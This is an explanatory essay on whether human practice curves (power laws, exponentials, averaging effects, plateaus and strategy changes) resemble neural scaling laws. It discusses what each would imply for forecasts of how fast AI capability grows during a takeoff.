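# Human practice curves and neural scaling laws as guides to how fast AI will improve

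## What do the two kinds of curve measure?

A learning curve is a graph of performance against the amount of practice, data or computation used. Psychologists have drawn learning curves for people since the nineteenth century. Machine learning researchers draw them for neural networks, the adjustable mathematical functions behind current AI systems. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a network's error to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. *Refining the Law of Practice* reports that practice makes people faster at a broad range of tasks, with large gains early and smaller ones later. As a neural network's training data grow, its error falls in much the same way. Whether this resemblance means anything matters to people who forecast AI, because any forecast of rapid improvement has to assume something about how much improvement the next unit of effort will bring.

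Several fields found these curves separately. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the idea to the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 published counts of the repetitions needed to memorise increasingly long lists of meaningless syllables. In 1899 William Bryan and Noble Harter described how people learn telegraph code, including periods when they stopped improving. Snoddy's 1926 study of a motor skill became early support for a power law of practice. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of the number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, says this turned the psychologists' curve into an economic law. Most recently, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how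 the error of modern neural networks fell with training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found power laws in all four.

### Power laws and exponentials

Both literatures mostly use two formulas to relate the remaining error, E, to the number of trials, n. A power law has the form E = a × n^(−b), where a is the error on the first trial and b, the exponent, determines how fast error falls as n grows. Multiplying n by a fixed factor always cuts the remaining error by the same proportion. An exponential curve has the form E = a × e^(−c(n−1)), and each added trial removes the same share of the remaining error.

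If error follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and starts at 1 on the first trial, it falls to a half at trial 4, a quarter at trial 16 and an eighth at trial 64. Each halving therefore takes four times as many total trials as the one before. On an exponential curve with the same error at trials 1 and 64, the error halves every 21 trials.

| Trial | Error, power law (exponent 0.5) | Error, exponential (halves every 21 trials) |
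|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 256 | 0.0625 | 0.0002 |

The power-law learner is well ahead at trial 16 but very far behind at trial 256. The smaller the exponent b, the more practice each halving takes. A halving multiplies the practice needed by 2^(1/b), which is 4 when b is 0.5 and 1,024 when b is 0.1. Hestness and colleagues found exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35 for neural networks.

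Changing the axes makes the two formulas easier to tell apart. Taking logarithms of the power law gives log E = log a − b log n, the equation of a straight line with slope −b. A power law therefore looks straight on a log-log plot, where equal distances along either axis represent equal multiples. An exponential looks straight when only the error axis is logarithmic (a semi-log plot), and on a log-log plot it bends downward more and more steeply. Viering and Loog recommend such plots partly because they make small departures from a straight line easier to see. But almost any curve looks straight over a short range. Novikov observes that the two shapes can be told apart only over long runs and a wide range of measurements, and psychologists still dispute which of them describes human practice.

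Few real curves fall toward zero. Even with long practice, nobody can press a key in response to a light instantly. The level that a curve approaches but does not pass is its asymptote, and researchers usually add it to the formula as a constant. Suppose that a response takes 1,300 milliseconds on the first trial, the asymptote is 300 milliseconds, and the exponent is again 0.5. The response times at trials 1, 4, 16 and 64 are then 1,300, 800, 550 and 425 milliseconds. The part above the asymptote halves at every step, from 1,000 to 125 milliseconds. The full response time falls by 38 percent at the first step but 23 percent at the last, so it flattens out on log-log axes even though the part above the asymptote follows an exact power law. An analyst has to estimate the asymptote before judging the curve's shape, because a bad estimate can make a power law look curved on those axes or make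 a different kind of curve look straight.

A plateau is also flat, but it ends. Novikov describes the telegraphers' plateau as a period when the skill was reorganising, from letters to words to phrases, while the score stayed the same. Averaging the curves of different learners can also produce a plateau that no individual learner had. Until a plateau ends, nobody can tell it from an asymptote by the scores alone.

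The relative learning rate is the improvement per trial divided by the improvement still to be made. For an exponential, this rate is constant, at about 3 percent per trial for the curve that halves every 21 trials. For a power law, it is the exponent divided by the trial number, n. With an exponent of 0.5, the learner removes 5 percent of the remaining error per trial around trial 10, 0.5 percent around trial 100 and 0.05 percent around trial 1,000. Both kinds of learner improve less per trial as less remains to be learned, but a power-law learner also gets worse at learning what remains.

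### What goes on each axis

Studies of human practice mostly follow one learner through time. The horizontal axis shows the number of trials or, for expertise that takes longer to acquire, years. The vertical axis shows response time, the number of errors, or a rating such as a chess player's. The choice of measure can change the shape of the curve. Novikov points out that an exponential curve becomes S-shaped if the researcher plots speed instead of time, or scores each attempt as simply right or wrong. In these cases, the slow start of the S comes from the scale rather than the learner.

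Scaling-law curves have loss, a model's average prediction error, on the vertical axis. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss on that prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of nine tenths gives a loss of 0.11. No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The asymptote of a language model's loss is called the irreducible loss, and the part above it is the reducible loss.

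The horizontal axis of a neural scaling curve shows the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), or compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). The usual approximation, which Novikov also uses, is that training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training examples (tokens, for a language model). A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore needs roughly 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

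Each point on such a curve comes from a separately trained model, so the curve does not track one model as it improves. Hestness and colleagues shuffled a training set and cut it into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, over a range of a hundredfold to a thousandfold. For each subset, they searched for the model size that suited it best. They scored every model on the same set of examples, which were in none of the training subsets. The work took about 50 years of graphics-processor time. The human equivalent would be to test many people once each, after different amounts of study, and let their brain size vary too.

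The tests also differ in whether they repeat what was practised. Ebbinghaus had to recite the syllables he had just studied, and studies of workers' productivity time the same job repeatedly. Machine learning researchers mostly care about performance on new examples. Viering and Loog regard this as an important difference between the two traditions. It limits how much we can infer from a shared curve shape, because getting faster at a repeated task is a different achievement from predicting unfamiliar text.

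### Three curves with one name

Machine learning researchers use "learning curve" for three different graphs, so a claim that learning is exponential or follows a power law means little unless the reader knows which graph it refers to.

One graph plots a model's error against the number of training examples. For example, researchers train one model from scratch on 1,000 examples and another on 2,000, then test each on new examples. Viering and Loog reserve the term "learning curve" for this graph and define it as the average error over many possible training sets of each size, because any single set may be unrepresentative.

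Another graph, which Viering and Loog call a training curve, plots error against optimisation steps. The training set stays fixed while an algorithm adjusts the parameters a little at a time. If the loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the parameters that curves upward everywhere, each step removes at least a fixed share of the remaining error, and the curve is exponential. Novikov adds that when the steps are noisy and of constant size, the curve levels off at a height proportional to the step size, so halving the step size halves that height. An asymptote can therefore result from the training procedure, and whoever runs the procedure can lower it.

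A scaling law relates a model's error to the total resources used, where parameters, data and compute can all vary. Developers use it to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on for a given budget.

| Curve | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Each point is | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human practice | Trials or years | Response time, errors or a rating | The same learner, later | The practised task |
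| Factory experience | Units built so far | Labour per unit | The same producer, later | The same product |
| Error by examples | Number of training examples | Error | A separately trained model | New examples |
| Error by optimisation step | Training steps so far | Loss | The same model, later | The training examples |
| Scaling law | Parameters, data or compute | Loss | A separately trained model | New examples |

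The human practice curve most closely resembles the training curve. In both, as Viering and Loog note, the horizontal axis counts repeated passes over the same material. AI forecasters mostly use scaling laws, which resemble the practice curve less.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Forecasters call it fast or slow according to how long it takes, but they disagree on what to time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents two influential definitions. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the passage from human-level to superintelligent AI fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some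 four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would require growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas the world economy now grows at around 3 percent and takes more than two decades to double.

Others use different milestones. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson measures from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the group's estimate as 1.5 years at full speed. That is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale but could be either fast or slow on Christiano's, because capability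 inside the laboratories may increase well before it affects output.

None of the learning curves has calendar time on its horizontal axis, except where psychologists count years of practice. To get from a scaling law to a date, a forecaster needs to know how fast the input grows and how much each increase improves capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. It multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds down. If each equal step in capability takes ten times the effective compute of the step before, capability rises by one step a year at that rate. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows tenfold a year.

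It matters even more once AI does the research that improves AI. Bostrom's model, as summarised in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book *Superintelligence*, divides the effort applied to a system by its "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further, to get its rate of improvement. When the system itself supplies most of the effort, effort grows with capability, and the outcome depends on whether recalcitrance grows faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from an equation in which the rate of improvement is proportional to capability raised to some power. Growth is slower than exponential if the power is below 1 and exponential if it is exactly 1. If the power is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, though Ord expects something outside the equation to intervene before then.

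The diminishing returns in these models are diminishing returns to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes them as ideas getting harder to find, so each improvement in AI takes more research effort than the last. A scaling law relates loss to training resources for a given set of methods, but research changes the methods. A small scaling exponent therefore does not determine the power in Ord's equation.

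## Does human practice follow a power law?

If human practice followed a power law, it would be a close counterpart to the power laws that Hestness and colleagues measured in neural networks. For about two decades, psychologists believed that practice did follow one. In *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice* (1981), Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that a power law fitted all 15 of their data sets better than an exponential. In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued that the law came from averaging different people's data, and that most individuals follow an exponential.

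### The case for the power law

Newell and Rosenbloom gathered experiments on motor skills, simple perceptual decisions, memory, complex routines and problem solving. One set of times came from women making cigars on a machine, another from people playing solitaire, and others from people tracing shapes in a mirror or reading inverted text. The measure was the time that each repetition took. The most general form of their law is

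T = A + B × (N + E)^(−β)

where T is the time taken on trial N, A is the asymptote and β is the exponent. E is the practice that the person had before the experiment began, counted in trials. B sets the amount of time that practice can remove, and if E is zero it is simply the time above the asymptote on the first trial. According to Roessingh and Hilburn (2000), in *The Power Law of Practice in adaptive training applications*, the estimates of β in 1981 lay between 0 and 1. They also point out that the law covers only tasks that people do at their own pace and to a fixed standard of accuracy. A pilot flying a standard circuit under air traffic control takes about the same time whatever the pilot's skill.

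A large E can make a power law look somewhat like an exponential, because it keeps the relative learning rate fairly steady for a while, as an exponential does. With E included, that rate is β divided by N + E. If β is 0.5, a complete beginner halves the time above the asymptote by trial 4, but someone who arrives with the equivalent of 100 trials of practice needs until trial 304. Over the first hundred trials, the beginner's relative learning rate falls a hundredfold, while the experienced person's falls only from 0.005 to 0.0025.

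*Learning by Chunking*, by Rosenbloom and Newell, describes a 1963 experiment by Robert Seibel in which a person faced a row of ten lights, with a button for each. On every trial some of the lights came on, and the person pressed the matching buttons. Seibel used all 1,023 patterns with at least one light on. The data run to an unusually long 76,725 trials, enough to go through every pattern 75 times, and they lie close to a straight line on log-log axes.

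A run of this length is hard to reconcile with a single exponential. If improvement were exponential, anyone who still had a measurable amount to gain after 50,000 trials would have made very little of their total gain in the first thousand. Seibel's data show both large early gains and continuing late ones. Rosenbloom and Newell explained these gains by chunking, in which people gradually store larger and larger patterns, and a simulation based on that idea also produced a power law.

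### Problems with the 1981 fits

Roessingh and Hilburn, at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, wanted a formula to predict trainee pilots' progress. Roessingh built the power law into a training device in 1993, but it predicted poorly, even though published fits typically accounted for 90 to 100 percent of the variation in the data. Roessingh and Hilburn partly blamed the way researchers had measured those fits.

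They infer that Newell and Rosenbloom took logarithms of the times and trial numbers, fitted a straight line, and reported how well the line matched the logarithms. Taking logarithms squeezes slow times together more than fast ones. If the formula predicts 50 seconds, times of 75 and 25 seconds both miss by 25 seconds, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale the slow one is 0.18 above the prediction and the fast one 0.30 below it. Converting back to seconds magnifies small misses. An error of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale turns a prediction of 50 seconds into 63. A line can therefore match the logarithms almost perfectly and still predict actual times poorly. The percentage of variation explained also depends on which part of the curve the researcher recorded. Trials from the steep early part raise it, and a long flat tail lowers it, because the formula predicts almost no change there and only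 noise remains.

*Refining the Law of Practice* notes that as people get faster, their response times vary less, roughly in proportion to the average. An ordinary fit in seconds therefore gives too much influence to the slow, erratic first trials, and taking logarithms reduces that influence. The logarithmic scale is defensible, but a figure of 97 percent on that scale is weak evidence for one smoothly falling curve over another.

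The other criticism is that the curve's shape depends on whether the horizontal axis measures trials or time spent practising. Roessingh and Hilburn convert the law from trials to time, which changes the curve because people fit more trials into an hour as they get faster. If there is no asymptote, speed grows as total practice time raised to the power β/(1 − β). Speed therefore rises more and more slowly when β is below 0.5, rises in a straight line when β is exactly 0.5, and accelerates indefinitely when β is above 0.5. Using the simple form of the law, without A or E, Newell and Rosenbloom estimated β at 0.81 for data that Neisser and colleagues published in 1963. At that exponent, every doubling of total practice time would eventually make a person about 19 times faster. The simple form accounted for 97.3 percent of the variation in those data, but it can't sensibly be extended much beyond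 them.

### How averaging makes a power law out of exponentials

Nearly all the curves in the 1981 collection were averages over several people. Imagine two learners who both start with an error of 1 and both follow exact exponentials. After n trials the fast learner's error is e^(−0.5n) and the slow learner's is e^(−0.05n). Their relative learning rates are 0.5 and 0.05, and neither rate ever changes. (These are instantaneous rates. Over one whole trial the fast learner removes 39 percent of the remaining error and the slow learner about 5 percent.)

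| Trials, n | Fast learner's error | Slow learner's error | Average error | Relative learning rate of the average | Steepness of the average on log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.275 | – |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.180 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.093 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.050 | 1.00 |

The relative learning rate of the average falls from 0.275 to about 0.055 in ten trials because the fast learner has nearly finished improving, and only the slow one contributes to the later improvement. Between trials 2 and 10, the slope on log-log axes changes so little that, with ordinary noise, a researcher could easily mistake the average for a power law with an exponent of about a half. By trial 20 the curve bends away from a straight line, since only one learner still has much to improve. In a bigger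 group, the line stays straight for longer because there are always slower learners still improving when the faster ones finish.

The same thing happens with real people. Buckmann, Gaschler and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment*, asked 19 people to push and pull at virtual chains to work out what kind of joint connected each pair of links. Each person did this for 32 chains, and by the last eight the average time had halved, from 30 seconds to 15. For the times averaged over everyone, a power law explained 91 percent of the variation and an exponential 85 percent. But when the researchers fitted each person separately, the exponential did better, explaining 58 percent on average compared with 46 percent for the power law. Both percentages are lower for individuals because single trials are noisy, and 19 people is a small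 sample. Still, both results come from the same trials, so the reversal can hardly be due to the task.

### The survey of 2000 and the APEX function

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort made this comparison on a much larger scale, using 40 data sets from 24 experiments, with 475 people and 7,910 learning series. A series is one person's times under one condition, and sometimes on one item, such as a single sum. Separating items matters because an average over easy and hard sums has the same bias as an average over fast and slow learners.

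The exponential fitted better than the power law in over 80 percent of cases (33 of 40 data sets, according to Buckmann and colleagues), with an average gain in fit of 17 percent. Both formulas had three adjustable constants (an asymptote, an amount to be learned and a rate), so the exponential's better fit was not due to an extra constant.

The survey also tested a formula that contains both curves. Its authors called it APEX:

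T = A + B × e^(−αN) × N^(−β)

This function is a power law if α is zero and an exponential if β is zero. The relative learning rate is α + β/N. Early in practice β/N is large, and the rate falls as it would under a power law. Later β/N approaches zero and the rate levels off near α. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.5, the rate is 0.06 at trial 10, 0.015 at trial 100 and 0.0105 at trial 1,000. A pure power law with the same β would give a rate of 0.0005 at trial 1,000.

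APEX fitted better than a power law with the extra term E for earlier practice, even though both have four constants. If APEX is right, a person's ability to learn what remains may decline at first but does not keep falling towards zero. Improvement late in practice then looks exponential, and the person gets close to the asymptote far sooner than a power law would predict. In the example, about a third of the excess time at trial 100 remains at trial 1,000 under a power law, compared with less than 0.01% under APEX.

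Some 15 to 20 percent of the series still favoured the power law. Noise must account for some of them, because among thousands of short, erratic series the wrong formula will sometimes fit better by luck. But some people may really improve according to a power law. In *Human learning*, Karl Newell (not Allen), Mayer-Kress and Liu treat a single person's improvement as the sum of several exponential processes that run at different speeds. Such a sum can match a power law so closely that the data cannot distinguish the two. The exponentials are then mixed within one learner, so fitting each person's data separately will not remove the mixing. They suspect that the power law is a special and perhaps idealised case.

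### Changes of strategy

The psychologist T. C. Rickard offered a different defence of the power law in 1997. People often switch methods as they practise a task. For example, when people are asked whether F + 9 = O, where the number means steps through the alphabet, most count the letters at first. After enough repetitions, they remember the answer. Rickard proposed that each method follows its own power law, and that the overall curve is a mixture of the two as remembering gradually replaces counting. If so, it is a mistake to fit a single formula, whether a power law or an exponential, to the whole curve.

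To test the idea, Rickard had people report their method on a third of the trials, estimated it for the rest, and fitted a separate power law to each method. The separate curves fit no better than a single curve by the usual measure, though they seemed to follow the times more closely on the graphs.

Other experiments recorded which method people used on every trial. In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter gave people two-digit arithmetic problems and 850 milliseconds to decide whether to recall the answer or work it out. Each problem was repeated many times, and people switched methods two or three times on a typical problem, often going back to calculation after they had recalled the answer. When the data were averaged over everyone, a single power law explained more than 99 percent of the variation, and fitting a separate curve to each method made almost no difference, but it clearly improved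 the fit for individuals. Across these experiments and a similar one from 1997, separate curves fit better than a single curve in all 46 comparisons.

That is good evidence that a change of method affects the shape of a person's curve. It does not show that a power law fits better than an exponential, because those comparisons were only among power laws.

### The delayed exponential

Strategy changes cause another problem, this one for both power laws and exponentials. Both formulas require improvement to be fastest at the start, but someone who counts through the alphabet for the first twenty trials may hardly improve at first, then speed up quickly once they begin to remember the answers, and finally level off.

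Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort took up the problem in 2018 with Nathan Evans, in *Refining the Law of Practice*. They added one constant, τ, for an initial delay:

T = A + B × (τ + 1)/(τ + e^(rN))

When τ is zero, this is the ordinary exponential with rate r. If τ is 10 and r is 0.1, 86 percent of the excess time remains after 10 trials, compared with 37 percent on the ordinary curve, and 7 percent remains after 50 trials, compared with 0.7 percent. The relative learning rate starts at 0.009 and rises towards 0.1, whereas on a power law it would fall throughout. Evans and colleagues gave the power law the same kind of delay, so that a slow start would not count against it.

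The new analysis also addressed a weakness in the survey of 2000. Two formulas with the same number of constants can differ in how many shapes they can take, and the more flexible one may fit better only because it fits noise. An earlier study of forgetting had found that exponentials were more flexible than power functions when the formula included an asymptote. The new analysis therefore scored each formula by an estimate of how well it would predict a response left out of the fit. It fitted everyone in an experiment together without averaging their curves, so that the group's data made the estimates for people with noisy data more stable.

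Of the 17 data sets from the earlier survey that they analysed again, 15 favoured an exponential of some kind.

| Best formula | Data sets | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed exponential | 11 | Some from each of the six kinds of task |
| Ordinary exponential | 4 | Motor learning, mental arithmetic, memory search, visual search |
| Delayed power law | 2 | Mental arithmetic |
| Ordinary power law | 0 | None |

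Most of these comparisons had a clear winner. A power law won twice, once clearly and once in a near tie. Two of the 17 sets came from Rickard's 1997 article, and the delayed exponential won both, narrowly in mental arithmetic and by a wide margin in alphabet arithmetic. Mental arithmetic is the most likely to be a real exception. *Refining the Law of Practice* suggests that it may involve several processes of different speeds, which is close to Karl Newell's proposal.

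The fitted constants are also evidence against the power law. One person in the motor-learning experiment practised a complicated sequence of key presses for several hundred trials. The fitted exponential gives this person a typical time of 6.3 seconds on the first trial and 1.7 seconds after unlimited practice. The power law gives 15.9 seconds and 0.11 seconds, and nobody can type a complicated sequence in 0.11 seconds. The two curves may not look very different within the range of the data, but a forecaster who had only the power law would expect a great deal of improvement that would never happen.

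The delayed exponential also fails in some cases. In 2004 Rickard published times for individual items in a hard version of alphabet arithmetic, and 71 percent of the series contained an abrupt jump from slow to fast. The delayed exponential fit these data better than the other three formulas. But in about half of all the series, people sometimes went back to the slow method after the jump. *Refining the Law of Practice* describes its formula as inadequate for these cases, because it overestimates both the later times and how much they vary.

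Laboratory sessions are also more regular than ordinary practice. *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets* (Kumar, Benjamin and colleagues, 2022) covers 39,157 people who played two games on Lumosity, a brain-training website, over a span of five years. The players practiced when they liked and took breaks of very different lengths. The model that described them best combined long-term skill with "task-set preparedness", roughly how ready a person is for that task at that moment. A graph of scores against the number of games played leaves out the breaks, so it doesn't separate the two. If readiness returns quickly after a break while skill builds slowly, a single player has two learning rates, and that player's curve could bend like the average of a fast and a slow learner's curves.

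### One learner and many

For one adult practising one task under steady conditions, an exponential that allows for a slow start is a better first guess than a power law. The relative learning rate stays level or rises until the person nears the asymptote. A change of method or a long interruption can break this pattern.

The shape of a practice curve also depends on how finely the practice time is divided. Roessingh and Hilburn give the example of a telegraph operator who trains for ten hours. Counting correct signals in two-hour blocks gives five points and perhaps a steady rise. Five-minute blocks give 120 points, which may show dips, peaks and plateaus.

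A power law often describes the average of many people well, and an employer training hundreds of recruits may need nothing more. Its exponent is harder to interpret because it depends on who is in the group. If the slow learner in the earlier example is replaced with one whose rate is 0.2, the steepness of the average at trial 10 goes from 0.55 to 2.1, although the fast learner has not changed. The average also doesn't describe any particular person. At trial 10 in the original example, the average error is 0.31, but one learner has an error of 0.61 and the other has almost none. The power laws of neural networks therefore more closely resemble those of groups, or of one person's average over many different items, than a single person getting faster at a single task.

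## Why do people stop improving, and how do they start again?

In the 1890s, William Bryan and Noble Harter studied telegraph learners who trained five or six days a week for many months. The learners' speed at receiving Morse code rose, stayed about the same for a while, and then rose again. Bryan and Harter thought that the learners could get no faster by writing messages down letter by letter, and sped up again once they began to listen for larger patterns. If they were right, the flat stretch was a plateau, a limit of the learners' method rather than of their ability.

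*Three Legacies of Bryan and Harter* says the way telegraphers improve is probably the most contentious issue to come out of this work. Many later psychologists doubted that the flat stretch, or plateau, existed. Psych Web's *Motor Activity*, an introductory text, reports that in 1967 Paul Fitts and Michael Posner found gradual improvement in almost all motor skills and wrote that there were "no plateaus". The psychologist Fred Keller called it the "phantom plateau", because people believed in it although it seldom occurred. In 2002 Charles Watson of Indiana University wrote to a mailing list on hearing research that the original plateaus were, statistically, "more in the eye of the beholder". He was more struck that, after months of training, the learners still showed no clear sign of reaching a top speed.

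People learning Morse code continued to report a plateau, often at about ten words a minute. Some of the people interviewed in Popular Electronics' *Break 10 WPM Code Barrier* (1974) thought that learners at this speed have to switch from copying letters to copying words, while others thought this was a coincidence. The Navy seemed to favour the second view, and its spokesman suggested that some people can copy fast code and others can't. If so, the "hump" is an asymptote for some recruits and the Navy should choose its recruits differently, whereas if the method is to blame, it should teach them to listen differently. *Plateaus and Asymptotes* makes the same point more generally, that plateaus and asymptotes need different remedies.

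### Breaks in 25,280 learning curves

A few short, noisy records aren't enough to show whether a flat stretch is real. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analyzed 25,280 curves of 500 scores each, from 22,460 users of Lumosity, the brain-training website that Kumar and colleagues also studied. Hardy worked for the company that runs the site. The curves came from four games, each lasting about a minute. Players judged whether a symbol matched the one before it in the first game, and the one two places back in the second. In the third, they gave the direction of the middle bird in a group of five, and in the fourth, they listed words that begin with three given letters.

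Averaged over players, the scores in every game followed a single power law, with an R² (the share of the variation that the formula explains) above 0.99. Individual players' curves looked different, as in the earlier studies of averaging. Donner and Hardy fitted each person's curve with up to ten power laws joined end to end, and most often chose two or three.

To keep extra pieces from fitting noise, Donner and Hardy removed isolated bad scores, required each piece to cover at least 50 games, and used a standard formula that penalises every added constant. They then tried the procedure on 4,000 artificial curves for which they knew the true number of pieces. The penalty was too weak, and the procedure split 48 percent of the curves that had only one piece, so they added a stricter test. They extended both the earlier and the later piece to the end of the curve, ignored the five scores that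 the earlier piece fitted worst, and kept the later piece only if it still improved the fit enough to justify its extra constants.

The stricter test cut false splits to 18 percent, but it missed the breaks in 22 percent of the artificial curves that had them. It got the number of pieces wrong in more than half of all the artificial curves. The evidence that breaks exist is therefore much better than the evidence for how many breaks any one person had.

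Even without the breaks, a single smooth curve summarizes most players' progress fairly well. After allowing for random variation between games, a single power law explained 86 percent of the variation in individual curves, and the joined power laws explained 91 percent. The breaks therefore account for about a third of what the single curve misses. Using exponentials for the pieces made almost no difference, so the study doesn't help much in choosing between the two formulas.

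The score dropped at 78 percent of the breaks. Yet within 50 more games, over 80 percent of the new pieces had passed the level the old curve would have reached. Because a procedure that looks for breaks may tend to place them at chance dips, Donner and Hardy joined pieces in random order, ran the same analysis on these control curves and subtracted the result. Both the drop and the later gain remained. The first piece typically lasted about 125 games, or two to three months.

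Donner and Hardy think a player at a break has switched to a strategy that is worse at first and better later. But Lumosity recorded only scores, so nobody saw a strategy change. Forgetting could explain the drop, though not the gain that followed. The sample also excludes everyone who quit before 500 games, who may include many people whose plateaus never ended.

### Catching the change of method

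Suzuki and Ohnishi did see a strategy change in their study, *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice*. Their one subject, a student, assembled the same small Lego model 2,325 times over twelve days and cut the time from 38.6 seconds to 2.83. They counted 12 plateaus, each a run of more than 50 trials without a new best time. The count is weak evidence that the student had stopped improving, because around trial 1,000 their fitted power law predicts an improvement of only 0.06 seconds over 50 trials. A single lucky time could stand as the record for that long while the student kept improving.

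Their close study of one slump is more convincing. On the third day, the student's best time in each session had settled at 4.3 to 4.4 seconds. It then rose to 4.8 seconds for three sessions before falling below 4. Most of the difference came from how the student attached the fourth block, because the ring and little fingers of the left hand were in the way. The student usually bent these fingers aside but sometimes spread them outwards.

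| Period | Trials with fingers spread | Sessions' best times achieved with fingers spread |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 11% | 27% |
| Slump | 31% | 50% |
| Breakthrough | 65% | 100% |

Suzuki and Ohnishi attribute the slump to competition between the two methods. The student had to choose between them on each trial, suppress an automatic habit, and adjust the surrounding movements. That would explain why a better method can make someone slower for a while.

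In 2016 Gray and Lindstedt argued that psychologists had neglected such dips, which they thought "should be viewed as periods of experimentation, discovery, trial & error". *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries* (Destefano and Gray, 2016) tested the idea on Space Fortress, a video game long used in psychology experiments. Nine students each played 248 five-minute games. Their average score rose smoothly, but no individual student's score did.

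The player flies a small ship around a fortress that shoots back. Ten hits, at least a quarter of a second apart, make the fortress vulnerable, and a quick double shot then destroys it. Mines appear and chase the ship, and nothing can damage the fortress while a mine is on the screen. The next mine arrives five seconds after the player destroys the fortress or a mine.

In game 74, one student, Player 3534, tried destroying the fortress too quickly for mines to appear, and so lost the points from mines. The score fell by about 2,000 points, or a fifth, and the player gave up the idea at once.

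The same player was on a plateau from hour 15 to hour 18 (an "hour" was eight games). In hour 19 the player's score, marks for flying and shooting accuracy all fell. The player still destroyed as many mines and fortresses as before, which suggests that this wasn't just a bad day. In hour 20 the score jumped. The player was now making the fortress vulnerable, waiting for a mine, shooting the mine and then destroying the fortress, often within a second. Destefano and Gray infer that the player spent hour 19 learning a new flight path that made this possible.

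From the score alone, the dip in hour 19 looks much like the one in game 74, so an observer can't tell from a dip whether a leap will follow. The explanation of hour 19 is also partly hindsight. Destefano and Gray picked out a dip followed by a leap and then looked for a measure that would account for it, but they never saw the player decide anything.

The evidence is more direct for Player 4171, who noticed that shooting a friendly mine counts as a hit on the fortress. After about 25 hours, this player began stopping at nine hits instead of ten and shooting a mine for the tenth. The change is obvious in a graph of how many hits the player had scored when each mine arrived. But it saved only about three points per mine, too few to show up as a leap in a game where a good player scores around 10,000.

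Some plateaus end without any new method. *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase* (Lowenscuss-Erlich, Karni and colleagues, 2024) describes how people level off within a practice session and may then do better a day or two later. Anyone who saw only the first session could mistake the plateau for a permanent limit.

### Years of experience

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson believed that most people level off at work or in a hobby long before they reach their limits. The Incidental Economist's *Why skills plateau* summarises his argument that after about 50 hours, people can avoid embarrassing mistakes without paying close attention, so they stop paying attention and soon stop improving. One of Ericsson's early examples was a college student who improved at a memory task by over 1,000 percent in several hundred hours of practice, which showed that the student's ordinary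 performance had been far below the limit.

Ericsson's remedy was deliberate practice. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) define it as practice in which a qualified teacher sets an individual student a goal and an exercise that gives immediate feedback. The student keeps trying and correcting mistakes until they can meet the goal. The main evidence was a 1993 study of musicians. According to *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, a review by critics, the most accomplished musicians had practised alone for an average of about 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands more than the others. Ericsson and two colleagues concluded that practice could largely account for differences in the level people finally reach.

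Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, tested that claim by combining 88 studies, which had more than 11,000 participants in total. They estimated how much of the variance in performance, a measure of how widely people differ, is associated with differences in accumulated practice. This share is the square of the correlation between practice and performance.

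| Field | Share of variance explained | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 |
| Sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 |
| Professions | Under 1% | Under 0.10 |

Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014) gives the share across all fields combined as about 12 percent, and Ericsson and Harwell give it as 14 percent.

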